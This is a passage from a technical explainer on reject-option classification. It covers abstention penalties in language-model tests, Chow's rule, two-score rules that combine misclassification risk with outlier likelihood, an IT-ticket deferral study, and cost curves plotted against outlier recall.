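Later papers have changed the points without changing the rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version in *Nature*, give t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer, according to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. At t = 0.75 the three versions look quite different:

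| | Correct | Declines | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for errors (2025)** | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| **Credit for declining (*Nature*)** | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Scaled points** | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| **Any of these, as penalties** | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each of the first three rows can be shifted and scaled to give the last. In all of them, the penalty for a wrong answer equals that for four needless rejections, compared with two in the skin-condition study. *I-CALM* (2026) announces scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. These are equivalent to penalties of 0, 0.3 and 1, so answering has a lower expected penalty than saying "I don't know" when confidence is above 0.7.

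The choice of scale matters when a score or a training run combines several values of t. Under the 2025 rule, one wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses as many points as nine at t = 0.5. He, He and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they trained one model to follow many confidence levels. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the strictest levels can dominate the training. Multiplying all the points by 1 − t keeps the penalty below 1 and leaves the best decision at each level unchanged. The researchers phased this factor in because using it in full from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to decline.

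As the announced level rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is still below the 90% required at the strictest level.

Models without such training may react more to the wording of the prompt than to the penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, although the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as high at 0.9. A high rate of declining is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the penalty.

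Tests also differ in how much help they give the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty without giving the model the confidence level that follows from it, to test whether the model adjusts on its own.

### Common faults

An analyst can easily count the same harm twice when error categories overlap. The species classifier made 110 wrong predictions at its original threshold, and 40 of them were missed outliers. If an analyst assigns a penalty of 1 to every wrong prediction and another 1 to every missed outlier, the total penalty for mistakes is 150 instead of 110. Each missed outlier is penalized twice, so the analyst has in effect set ε₂ to 2 without intending to.

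Frequency can also be counted twice. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of a class has the same effect on decisions as doubling the penalty for missing it. A clinic that raises ε₂ because it sees many rare conditions, and then tests on a sample with many of them, has counted their frequency twice. The penalty should describe the harm of one missed case, and the outlier share should account for how often such cases occur.

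Another mistake is to choose the penalties after seeing the results. With ε₁ at 0.5, the stricter species threshold beats the original by 0.206 to 0.210 (lower is better). With ε₁ at 0.6, the original wins by 0.230 to 0.238. Both values of ε₁ seem reasonable, so anyone who has seen the counts can pick a threshold and then justify the penalty that favors it. Writing down the penalties and the reasons for them before the test prevents this. Moon took a similar precaution with his hypotheses by storing a digital fingerprint of the plan before the main run, though he acknowledges that the record is largely self-attested.

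A rejection penalty can also be so low or so high that a trivial policy wins. Suppose the species classifier would name 160 of the 800 inliers wrongly if it never rejected anything. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake and 0 for a correctly rejected outlier, the costs per photograph are:

| ε₁ | Reject everything | Stricter threshold | Original threshold | Predict on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
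| **0.05** | **0.040** | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| **0.5** | 0.400 | **0.206** | 0.210 | 0.360 |
| **1** | 0.800 | 0.366 | **0.310** | 0.360 |
| **1.5** | 1.200 | 0.526 | 0.410 | **0.360** |

At a penalty of 0.05, switching off the classifier gives the lowest cost, and at 1.5, switching off the reject option does. Either result may be correct if the penalty is realistic. For example, a hospital with plenty of available dermatologists may not need the classifier. But the penalty then almost entirely determines the result, so the test provides little information about how well the system chooses which inputs to reject. Reporting the system's cost alongside the costs of these two trivial policies makes this easy to spot.

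Sometimes declining every question scores best because the systems are weak. At t = 0.75, all 12 of Moon's model versions scored below 0, the score for declining everything. Moon reports that four leading models in the *Nature* study declined more often as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they too did worse than a model that always declines. When Moon's models had to answer every question, they got only 35–61% right. A model that is right half the time and never declines averages −1 point per question at t = 0.75. As Moon notes, a negative score can't show whether a model knew too little or chose badly when to answer.

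## Turning penalties into a rule for accepting or rejecting

Once the penalties are set, the best system takes whichever action, predicting or rejecting, has the lower expected penalty for each input.

### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, there are no outliers. In the butterfly example, the classifier's confidence in "painted lady" was 0.55. If that number is accurate, the prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong. With a penalty of 1 for an accepted error and 0.5 for a rejected inlier, the expected penalty is 0.45 for predicting and 0.5 for rejecting, so the system should predict. If the penalties are 5 and 1 instead, the expected penalty is 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 for predicting and 1 for rejecting, so the system should reject.

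In general, let p be the probability of the predicted class. The system should accept when

(1 − p)ℓ ≤ ε₁, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − ε₁/ℓ.

Chow's rule, from his 1970 paper, accepts a prediction only if its confidence reaches a cut-off set by the penalties for errors and rejections. Penalties of 1 for an error and 0.5 for a rejection give a cut-off of 50%, and penalties of 5 and 1 give 80%. The dermatologist who thought one accepted error was as bad as ten needless referrals would need a cut-off of 90%. The confidence level t in the language-model tests is the same cut-off, but the examiners choose t first and calculate the penalty from it.

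If some confusions are worse than others, the conditional risk r(x) replaces (1 − p)ℓ. This risk is the sum, over all classes, of each class's probability times the loss the prediction would cause if that class were the true one. The system should accept when r(x) ≤ ε₁.

The most probable class does not always have the lowest expected loss. In the PRTools fruit example, calling a pear an apple costs 9 and any other confusion costs 1. If a fruit has a probability of 0.85 of being an apple and 0.15 of being a pear, "apple" has an expected cost of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 and "pear" only 0.85. A classifier should therefore choose "pear", or reject if it can do so at a cost of 0.2. The Bayes classifier always picks the class with the lowest expected loss, using the true probabilities.

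### Adding outliers

When some inputs are outliers, the system must also account for the probability that an input belongs to no known class. That probability depends on the outlier share π and the density ratio g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x), where p_O(x) and p_I(x) are the likelihoods of the input under the outlier and inlier distributions.

Franc and colleagues derive the best rule by comparing the two actions on a single input. Inliers that look like x make up a share of all inputs proportional to (1 − π)p_I(x), and outliers that look like x a share proportional to πp_O(x). The contributions to the expected cost are therefore:

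- **Predict:** (1 − π)p_I(x) · r(x) + πp_O(x) · ε₂
- **Reject:** (1 − π)p_I(x) · ε₁ + πp_O(x) · ε₃

Predicting is at least as good as rejecting when the first line is no larger than the second. Moving the ε₃ term to the left and dividing everything by (1 − π)p_I(x) gives Theorem 1 of their 2023 paper, which is to accept when

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) ≤ ε₁.

The quantity π/(1 − π) · g(x) is the outlier odds, the chance that the input is an outlier divided by the chance that it is an inlier. The left side is therefore the expected loss on an inlier plus the outlier odds times the extra penalty for missing an outlier. If π is 0, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If an input could never be an inlier, g(x) is infinite and the system should reject it.

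Suppose a patient's photograph has r = 0.2 and g = 0.5, and the penalties are those of the skin-condition study (ℓ = 1, ε₁ = 0.5, ε₂ = 1, ε₃ = 0). The score on the left side depends on the outlier share:

| Outlier share | Outlier odds | Score | Decision (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **44%** | 0.44/0.56 × 0.5 ≈ 0.39 | 0.2 + 0.39 = 0.59 | Reject |
| **20%** | 0.20/0.80 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325 | Accept |

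We can check the top row by computing the expected costs. Odds of 0.39 correspond to a 28% chance that the patient has a rare condition. The expected cost of predicting is therefore 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.2 ≈ 0.42, and the expected cost of rejecting is 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36, which confirms that rejecting has the lower expected cost.

The decision changes from accept to reject when outliers exceed 37.5% of cases. In the skin-condition study, outliers made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the tele-dermatology data they came from. A rule suited to the test set would therefore reject this patient's photograph, but a clinic with the original mix of cases should accept it.

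The value of ε₃ can also determine whether the system should accept the photograph. If a correctly rejected outlier costs 0.5 and a missed one still costs 1, the gap is 0.5, and the score at a 44% outlier share falls to about 0.40, so the system should accept.

### Why the rule needs two scores

The formula uses r(x) to measure the risk of misclassification and g(x) to measure unfamiliarity. Here are four photographs under the skin-condition penalties, with an outlier share of 20%:

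| Photograph | r(x) | g(x) | Score | Decision (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: clear and familiar** | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.075 | Accept |
| **B: ambiguous but familiar** | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.625 | Reject |
| **C: clear but unfamiliar** | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.65 | Reject |
| **D: somewhat doubtful on both counts** | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.60 | Reject |

A threshold on r(x) alone cannot separate A from C, and a threshold on g(x) alone cannot separate A from B. Photograph D shows why the scores have to be added. Its risk of misclassification is 0.30 and its outlier term is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30. A system that checked each separately against the limit of 0.5 would accept the photograph, but their sum is 0.60, which exceeds the limit.

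If we plot r(x) on one axis and g(x) on the other, a straight line separates the inputs to accept from those to reject. The penalties and the outlier share determine its slope and position. Franc and colleagues show that the best boundary is still a straight line when an operator sets limits on rejected inliers and missed outliers instead of setting penalties.

The systems in the skin-condition study rejected cases on the outlier score alone. Suppose two patients each have an outlier score of 0.1. The classifier gives the first a probability of 0.85 for eczema. It gives the second 0.40 for eczema and 0.35 for psoriasis, and spreads the rest over other common conditions. If these probabilities are accurate, "eczema" has a 15% chance of being wrong for the first patient and a 60% chance for the second. The expected penalty for rejecting either patient is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because rejection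 carries no penalty in the 10% of cases where the condition is rare.

The system should therefore name eczema for the first patient and reject the second, but no threshold on the outlier score can do both. With these penalties, the best rule is to accept when p ≥ 0.5 + u/2, where p is the highest probability of any common condition and u is the outlier score. A threshold on u alone may not minimise the cost that Guha Roy and colleagues used to compare their systems, so either system might have reached a lower cost with a better rejection rule.

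Thresholding the confidence score alone has a different weakness. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that the score can be misleading when the outliers all belong to one class that is missing from the training data.

Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of showing an unlisted beetle, a 15% chance of showing listed species A and a 5% chance of showing listed species B. A perfect classifier of A and B would give A a probability of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. For another photograph, the chances are 10%, 50% and 40%, and the same classifier gives A only 0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.56, so the probable outlier gets the higher confidence. In the paper's extreme example, the known classes are always equally likely, so every input gets the same confidence and a threshold can't tell any of them apart.

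### Estimating the two scores from data

Nobody knows r(x) and g(x) exactly, so a real system has to estimate them. An ordinary classifier already provides an estimate of r(x), which is 1 minus its confidence score if every accepted error carries a penalty of 1. The density ratio g(x) is harder to estimate because it depends on outliers that the developers may never have seen.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method can learn a nearly optimal rule from inliers alone if it has to work for every possible outlier distribution. The training photographs of listed beetles would be the same whether the future outliers were moths or other beetles, but the best rule would differ. A method can still work well on particular kinds of outliers, but its success then relies on an assumption about what outliers look like.

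*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the 2023 paper, describes two ways to estimate the rule. Both are "plug-in" methods, which put estimates into the formula in place of the true values. (The paper writes the density ratio the other way up, so unfamiliar inputs have low values.)

The "black-box" method needs only inliers for training. It combines the classifier's confidence score with an outlier score from any existing detector, according to the formula. It requires no retraining, but the result depends on how closely the detector's score tracks the density ratio.

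The "loss-based" method also uses unlabelled inputs from a system in use, which are a mixture of inliers and outliers. Alongside the main classifier, the researchers train a second one to tell labelled inliers from the mixture. From its output they can estimate m(x), how much more likely an input is in the mixture than among the inliers. If a share a of the mixture consists of inliers, then

m(x) = a + (1 − a)g(x), so g(x) = (m(x) − a)/(1 − a).

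The estimate of a is the average of m(x) over examples that are certainly not outliers, for which g(x) is 0. If 90% of the mixture is inliers, a is 0.9, and an input with m(x) = 1.4 has a density ratio of (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5. Dividing by 0.1 magnifies errors in m(x) tenfold. If m(x) is 1.00 but the estimate is 0.95, the estimated density ratio is 0.5 instead of 1.

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that using estimates raises the cost above the lowest possible one by at most four times the combined average error in the class probabilities and in the estimated chance that an input is an inlier. The rule is therefore nearly optimal if the estimates are accurate, though a user usually can't measure how accurate they are.

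The researchers tested both methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with outliers from several other collections. They penalised accepting an outlier three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified input. They calculated the average penalty on accepted inputs at each rejection rate and summarised the results as the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better.

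The loss-based method usually did best when the unlabelled mixture contained the same kind of outliers as the test. With photographs of places as outliers, it scored 0.199, against 0.338 for confidence alone and 0.318 for the better of two black-box versions. But it can do worse than a method that learns from no outliers if the mixture contains the wrong kind. With random internet images in the mixture and house numbers in the test, it scored 0.289, against 0.205 for the best black-box version.

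On ImageNet, the best version of the black-box method had the lowest score on five of eight sets of outliers but did worse than confidence alone on the other three. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results to detectors that did not recognise the outliers very well.

An earlier method called SIRC, by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies functions of the two scores instead of adding them. Franc and colleagues confirm that SIRC works well in practice, but show that the sum is better when the scores are close to the true r(x) and g(x).

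### Comparing correct and wrong predictions

Heng and Soh compare the inputs that a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, whatever the reason for the error, instead of modeling inliers and outliers separately. Their ideal score is p_c(x)/p_w(x), the likelihood of the input among correct predictions divided by its likelihood among wrong ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions for any given share of correct predictions rejected.

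The penalties determine whether this single ratio is enough. If all wrong predictions share one penalty and all rejections share another (ℓ = ε₂ and ε₁ = ε₃), only the total chance of a wrong prediction matters. The ratio then ranks inputs correctly, so a system needs no separate outlier score.

Under the skin-condition penalties, the ratio p_c/p_w is not enough to decide whether to reject, because rejecting an inlier has a penalty of 0.5 and rejecting an outlier has a penalty of 0. Suppose two cases have the same ratio, each with a 46% chance of a wrong prediction, so the expected penalty for predicting is 0.46. If the first is certainly a common condition, the penalty for rejecting it is 0.5, so the system should predict. If the second has a 46% chance of being a rare condition and no other source of error, the expected penalty for rejecting it is only 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27, so the system should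 reject.

Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by first sorting the training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Their Δ-KNN score then compares a new input's distances to its nearest neighbours in each group, measured using the network's internal features. If the distance is 2 to the correct group and 6 to the incorrect group, the score is ln 6 − ln 2 ≈ 1.1. Swapping the distances gives about −1.1, which makes the system more likely to reject the input.

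Such a score doesn't require accurate class probabilities, but the proof that it is optimal assumes that the number of training examples in both groups grows without limit. The score can also be uninformative for outliers far from all the training data. If the distances are 50 and 52, the score is about 0.04, which is close to neutral even though the input resembles nothing the classifier has learned. Heng and Soh also propose adding a distance score to one based on the classifier's output, since each may compensate for the other's weaknesses.

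### Calculated and tuned thresholds

An operator can calculate a threshold from the penalties, as in Chow's rule. Alternatively, they can try many thresholds on labelled data not used in training and keep the one with the lowest total penalty.

A calculated threshold works only if the scores are accurate as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only 60% of them are, a system that applies the 80% cut-off will accept predictions that cost more than a rejection. The outlier term also needs accurate values, but many outlier detectors produce scores in arbitrary units that only rank the inputs.

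For a tuned threshold, ranking is enough. With two scores, the operator also has to tune the weight of the outlier score, by accepting when

estimated r(x) + μ · outlier score ≤ λ

and choosing the pair of numbers μ and λ with the lowest cost. The labelled data must include outliers like those the system will meet, in realistic proportions. If the outlier share in the data is wrong, the operator can give each outlier more or less weight in the total. For the skin-condition test set, counting each outlier as about a third of a case would bring the outlier share from 44% down to 20%.

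A calculated threshold can be updated as soon as the penalties change, without new labels. If the classifier is calibrated, its probabilities can also be adjusted for a new outlier share. In the skin-condition study, the outlier share rose from 11% in training to 44% in the test, which multiplied the average odds of an outlier by about 6.3. If a classifier's probabilities matched the training mix, an outlier score of 0.1 would correspond to a probability of about 0.41 in the test mix. This adjustment assumes that the new outliers resemble the old ones, but the study deliberately used different rare conditions in training and testing.

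### A test on IT support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies both approaches to IT help desk tickets. The system either routes a ticket to one of eight categories, such as hardware or purchasing, or defers it to a person. The penalty is 0 for a correct route, 1 for human sorting and 5 for a wrong route, so by Chow's rule the system should route a ticket when its chosen category is at least 80% likely to be right. There were no outliers, because every ticket belonged to one of the eight categories. Gupta chose the penalties for illustration and did not measure them at a real help desk.

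The public dataset contains 47,837 tickets. Gupta trained four classifiers on 33,486 of them, used 4,784 to choose each threshold from five values between 0.5 and 0.9, and tested the result once on the remaining 9,567. Three classifiers were traditional models based on word counts, and the fourth was DistilBERT, a small language model further trained on the tickets.

| Classifier | Accuracy without deferral | Tuned threshold | Cost if it routes everything | Cost with tuned threshold | Reduction |
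|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 84.7% | 0.60 | 0.763 | 0.472 | 38.1% |
| **Support vector machine** | 86.3% | 0.70 | 0.687 | 0.434 | 36.7% |
| **Random forest** | 81.8% | 0.60 | 0.910 | 0.571 | 37.3% |
| **DistilBERT** | 87.7% | 0.90 | 0.615 | 0.396 | 35.5% |

Deferral reduced the modelled cost for all four classifiers. Logistic regression still routed 70.5% of the tickets, and the share of all tickets it misrouted fell from 15.3% to 3.5%.

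None of the tuned thresholds was the calculated value of 0.80. At 0.80, logistic regression would have cost 0.556 per ticket, about 18% more than at 0.60. The reason is that its confidence was too low. From the coverage and accuracy that Gupta reports at each threshold, we can work out how often the classifier was right in each range of scores:

| Confidence score | Share of predictions that were right |
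|---|---|
| **0.50–0.60** | about 73% |
| **0.60–0.70** | about 84% |
| **0.70–0.80** | about 91% |

Tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.80 were therefore worth routing, but a system using the calculated threshold would have deferred them. DistilBERT's best threshold, by contrast, was above 0.80, which suggests that its predictions with scores just above 0.80 were right less than 80% of the time.

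The threshold that works best on the tuning data may not be the best on the test data. When Gupta later searched the logistic regression thresholds in steps of 0.01, the best value on the tuning data was 0.65, but its cost on the test data was 0.482, slightly worse than the 0.472 at 0.60. He also tried 16 combinations of costs for sorting and wrong routes. The tuned policy beat both routing everything and deferring everything in 14 of them. In one of the other two, where sorting cost 1.5 and a wrong route cost 2, its cost was 0.2% higher than that of the better trivial policy.

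Gupta also tested four general-purpose language models without training them on the tickets: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and a small version of Llama 3. Each model received the category names and had to give an answer with a confidence level. He ran every model with and without examples in the prompt, for a total of eight conditions, all on the same 1,000 tickets.

The models were right on only 25.5% to 47.7% of the tickets, and they were far too confident. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but was right on 45.9% of them. A system that trusted this number would have routed every ticket, at an average cost of 5 × 0.541 ≈ 2.71 per ticket, compared with 1 for deferring every ticket.

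Gupta therefore recalibrated the confidence levels on 500 separate tickets with isotonic regression. This method replaces each confidence level with an estimate of how often the model is right at that level, and never gives a higher level a lower estimate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.33–0.59 to less than 0.05. With the calculated cut-off of 80%, the system then deferred all 1,000 tickets in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, it routed 19 tickets, all correctly, for a cost of 0.981.

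Once the scores were recalibrated, the main problem was that they did too little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated score averages to the model's accuracy, which was below 50% for every model. It can exceed 80% for some tickets only if the model's original confidence identifies a group of tickets that it usually gets right. GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000, which recalibration changed to 0.480. That matched its average accuracy but gave no basis for choosing between tickets. Recalibration prevented the system from routing tickets at a loss, but it could not add information that the original score lacked.

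Tuning a threshold on the same 500 tickets would have made little difference. A tuned threshold would still route only tickets above a confidence level where at least about 80% of predictions were right, and most of the models had no such level.

A better ranking would have to come from another signal. For each ticket, Gupta calculated the share of the eight conditions that gave the same answer. In seven of the eight conditions, this agreement separated correct answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, but measuring it requires running all the models on every ticket. He did not test agreement as a rule for deferring.

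The results also don't show that trained classifiers are generally better than language models at this task. The trained classifiers learned the categories from more than 33,000 labelled tickets, while the language models were given at most 24 examples and no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". None of the four language models was among the strongest available in 2026.

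## Drawing and reading cost against outlier recall

A trust curve plots cost against outlier recall at every threshold an operator could choose. Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues (2006) had already studied classification and rejection together in *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*. In the systems they examined, one stage tells the known classes apart and another rejects whatever lies outside them. They warned that improving one stage may harm the other, and used curves of both kinds of performance to choose the model and the threshold.

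### Sweeping the threshold

Suppose we have a labelled test set and an outlier score for each input, where a high score means the system should reject. The curve takes one pass through the data:

1. Sort the inputs from the highest outlier score to the lowest.
2. Start with a threshold above every score, so that the system accepts everything.
3. Lower the threshold past one input, which the system now rejects. If several inputs have the same score, move past all of them at once.
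4. Count the rejected inliers, accepted errors and missed outliers, multiply each count by its penalty, and divide the total by the number of inputs.
5. Plot this cost against the share of outliers rejected so far, and return to step 3 until the system rejects everything.

Each additional rejection changes the total cost by a known amount, so the total can be updated without a full recount. With the skin-condition penalties (1 for an accepted error or a missed outlier, 0.5 for a rejected inlier), rejecting an outlier lowers the total by 1. Rejecting an inlier lowers the total by 0.5 if the classifier would have misclassified the inlier, and raises it by 0.5 if the classifier would have been correct.

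Rejecting an outlier moves the curve to the right, while rejecting an inlier moves it straight up or down, so several thresholds can have the same recall but different costs. When comparing two systems at a given recall, we should choose the threshold by the same rule for both, such as taking the first one that reaches that recall.

A system with two scores can reach a given recall with many combinations of settings. Franc and colleagues face the same problem when they plot accepted inliers against accepted outliers. For each limit on accepted outliers, they keep the combination that accepts the most inliers. The equivalent for a cost curve is to keep the combination with the lowest cost at each recall.

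Here are five points on the curve of an invented system, A, tested on 800 inliers and 200 outliers. At a recall of 0.8, A has the same counts as the species classifier at its original threshold, but the rest of A's curve is different.

| Outlier recall | Rejected inliers | Accepted errors | Missed outliers | Cost per input | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 160 | 200 | 0.360 | 0.640 |
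| **0.5** | 80 | 110 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.744 |
| **0.8** | 200 | 70 | 40 | **0.210** | 0.828 |
| **0.9** | 340 | 45 | 20 | 0.235 | 0.865 |
| **1** | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | none accepted |

The cost falls at first because the inputs with the highest outlier scores are mostly outliers and errors. It is lowest at a recall of 0.8 and then rises, because the last few outliers look so much like inliers that the system has to reject hundreds of inliers to catch them.

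### Why accuracy keeps rising

The last column of the table gives the other version of the trust curve, which Guha Roy and colleagues also plotted. They divided the number of correct predictions by the number of accepted inputs, counting every accepted outlier as wrong, and found that their diverse ensemble was more accurate than the baseline at every outlier recall. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) subtract this quantity from 1 to get the share of accepted inputs that are mistakes.

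As outlier recall rises from 0.8 to 0.9, system A's accuracy rises from 0.828 to 0.865, but its cost rises too. The stricter threshold rejects 160 more inputs: 20 outliers, 25 inliers the classifier would have misclassified, and 115 inliers it would have classified correctly.

Accuracy rises because the classifier was right on only 72% of these 160 inputs, compared with 83% of all the inputs it had been accepting. Removing a group with below-average accuracy always raises the average, even if the classifier was right on most of the group. The total cost also includes rejected inputs. Avoiding 45 mistakes lowers the total cost by 45, but rejecting 140 more inliers adds 70, so the total rises by 25, or 0.025 per input.

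An operator therefore can't use an accuracy curve to decide where to stop. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) points out that a system can meet any minimum accuracy on accepted inputs by rejecting everything, so a test with such a requirement must also favor systems that reject less. A rejection penalty also favors these systems, and its size determines by how much.

Accuracy can also hide a problem with one of the classes. In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) tested classifiers on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 102 of them benign and 45 malignant. As the threshold became stricter, accuracy on the accepted patients rose, but precision and recall, which measure how well the classifier handles one of the two classes, fell. A cost curve with the same penalty for every accepted error would hide the same problem.

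### Splitting the cost in two

The cost at any point on the curve is the sum of a part from the inliers and a part from the outliers. Let R be the outlier recall and I(R) the average penalty per inlier at that recall, which is the share of inliers rejected times ε₁ plus the share accepted and named wrongly times ℓ. If correctly rejected outliers have no penalty, then

cost = (1 − π) · I(R) + π · (1 − R) · ε₂.

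At a recall of 0.8, system A has 200 rejected inliers at 0.5 each and 70 errors at 1 each, a total of 170 over 800 inliers. So I(0.8) is 0.2125, and the cost is 0.8 × 0.2125 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.210, as in the table. (If ε₃ is above 0, the formula gains a term πRε₃, which is the same for every system at the same recall.)

Now compare A with a second invented system, B. At a recall of 0.5, B rejects 60 inliers and makes 116 errors. At 0.8 it rejects 240 and makes 80 errors, and at 0.9 it rejects 400 and makes 50. It has the same endpoints as A. The average penalties per inlier are:

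| Outlier recall | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| **0.5** | 0.188 | **0.183** |
| **0.8** | **0.213** | 0.250 |
| **0.9** | **0.269** | 0.313 |
| **1** | 0.500 | 0.500 |

B is slightly better when the operator wants to catch only the most obvious outliers, and A is better when they want to catch nearly all.

### Comparing two systems at the same recall

At the same recall, both systems miss the same share of outliers, so the second part of the formula is identical and their costs differ by (1 − π) times the difference in I(R). At a recall of 0.8, A's advantage is 0.0375 per inlier, which is 0.036 per input if 5% of inputs are outliers, 0.030 if 20% are, and 0.021 if 44% are. A has the lower cost in all three cases. Raising the penalty for a missed outlier from 1 to 5, or to 500, doesn't change the gap at this recall.

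Which system has the lower cost at a given recall therefore doesn't depend on the outlier share or the harm of a miss, two of the quantities that are hardest to know. This is a benefit of comparing systems at equal recall, in addition to adjusting for differences in calibration.

It depends on ℓ and ε₁, which determine I(R), and on the kind of outliers in the test. With different outliers, each system would need a new threshold to reach a recall of 0.8, and one system's threshold might have to move much further than the other's.

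The share of inliers rejected, averaged evenly over all levels of outlier recall, equals 1 minus AUROC. The diverse ensemble had an AUROC of 83.0% and the baseline ensemble 76.4%, so on average the diverse ensemble rejected 17.0% of the inliers and the baseline 23.6%. With a penalty of 0.5 per rejection, this difference lowers the average rejection penalty by 0.033 per inlier, though some of the extra accepted inliers will be misclassified. AUROC doesn't count those errors, and it gives every level of recall equal weight, including levels at which nobody would run the system.

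### Where the curves start and end

At the right-hand end, the system rejects everything and the cost is (1 − π)ε₁. For A and B that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.400. Every system tested on the same data with the same penalties ends at this point, because the classifier no longer has any influence on the result. (A system may reject its last outlier while it still accepts some inliers. Its curve then reaches a recall of 1 early and moves vertically to the same final cost.)

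Any two curves must therefore converge on the right, however different the systems are, so a small gap at a recall of 0.98 is not evidence that the systems are about equally good.

At the left end, the system accepts everything, and the cost depends on the penalty for missed outliers and on how often the classifier classifies inliers correctly. A and B both start at 0.360 because both classify 80% of inliers correctly. The diverse ensemble classified 76.3% correctly and the baseline ensemble 72.9%. That difference alone makes the diverse ensemble's starting cost about 0.019 lower on the dermatology test set.

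A straight line between the two ends of the curve shows the cost of using a score that contains no information. A system that ignores its scores and rejects a random 30% of inputs catches 30% of the outliers on average, and its cost is 30% of the way from the cost of accepting everything to the cost of rejecting everything. The distance between the line and the curve therefore shows how much the score contributes. At a recall of 0.8, the line for system A is at 0.392, and A's cost is 0.210.

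For the same reason, a score that takes only one value, such as GPT-4o-mini's confidence of 1.000 on every IT ticket, gives only the two endpoints of the sweep. Reaching any point between them requires choosing at random which tickets to reject.

### Where the lowest point lies

The outlier share and the missed-outlier penalty do affect the shape of a single curve. Moving to a higher recall usually adds inlier penalties and reduces missed-outlier penalties, and π and ε₂ determine how much the second effect counts. Here is system A's cost for three outlier shares, and for a missed-outlier penalty of 5:

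| Outlier recall | 5% outliers | 20% outliers | 44% outliers | 20% outliers, ε₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.552 | 1.160 |
| **0.5** | **0.203** | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| **0.8** | 0.212 | **0.210** | 0.207 | 0.370 |
| **0.9** | 0.260 | 0.235 | **0.195** | **0.315** |
| **1** | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.400 |

Of the five recalls, the best is 0.5 if outliers are rare, 0.8 if they make up a fifth of the inputs, and 0.9 if they make up 44%. With a penalty of 1, the best recall changes from 0.5 to 0.8 at an outlier share of about 7.7%, and from 0.8 to 0.9 at about 36%. Above about 70%, rejecting every input has the lowest cost.

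The last column follows Ling and Sheng's rule that a class's frequency and the penalty for missing it have the same effect on decisions. The best recall with 20% outliers and a penalty of 5 is the same as with about 56% outliers and a penalty of 1.

We can compute every column without new predictions by putting a different π into the formula, because the first table already contains the inlier penalties at each recall. This assumes that the new outliers are about as hard to detect as the old ones and that the mix of classes among the inliers stays the same.

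Reweighting is often necessary, because the proportions in a test set usually reflect what data the researchers had. Narasimhan and colleagues used equal numbers of inliers and outliers in their main tests and reported other mixes in an appendix. For a system already in use, they suggest estimating the share of outliers from the unlabelled inputs it receives, with the same method they use to estimate the density ratio. But Franc and colleagues point out that in practice this share is unknown and often changes over time. A single estimate may soon be out of date, so it is safer to draw the curve for a low, a middle and a high share.

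The outlier share can also change which system has the lower minimum:

| | Lowest cost, 5% outliers | Lowest cost, 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.203 (recall 0.5) | **0.210** (recall 0.8) |
| **B** | **0.198** (recall 0.5) | 0.240 (recall 0.8) |

An operator free to choose any threshold should prefer B with 5% outliers and A with 20%. The preference switches at a share of about 9%. This is consistent with the comparison at equal recall, where B has the lower cost at a recall of 0.5 and A has the lower cost at 0.8, whatever the outlier share. The share determines which recall the operator should choose. If one system had the lower cost at every recall, it would also have the lower minimum cost whatever the share.

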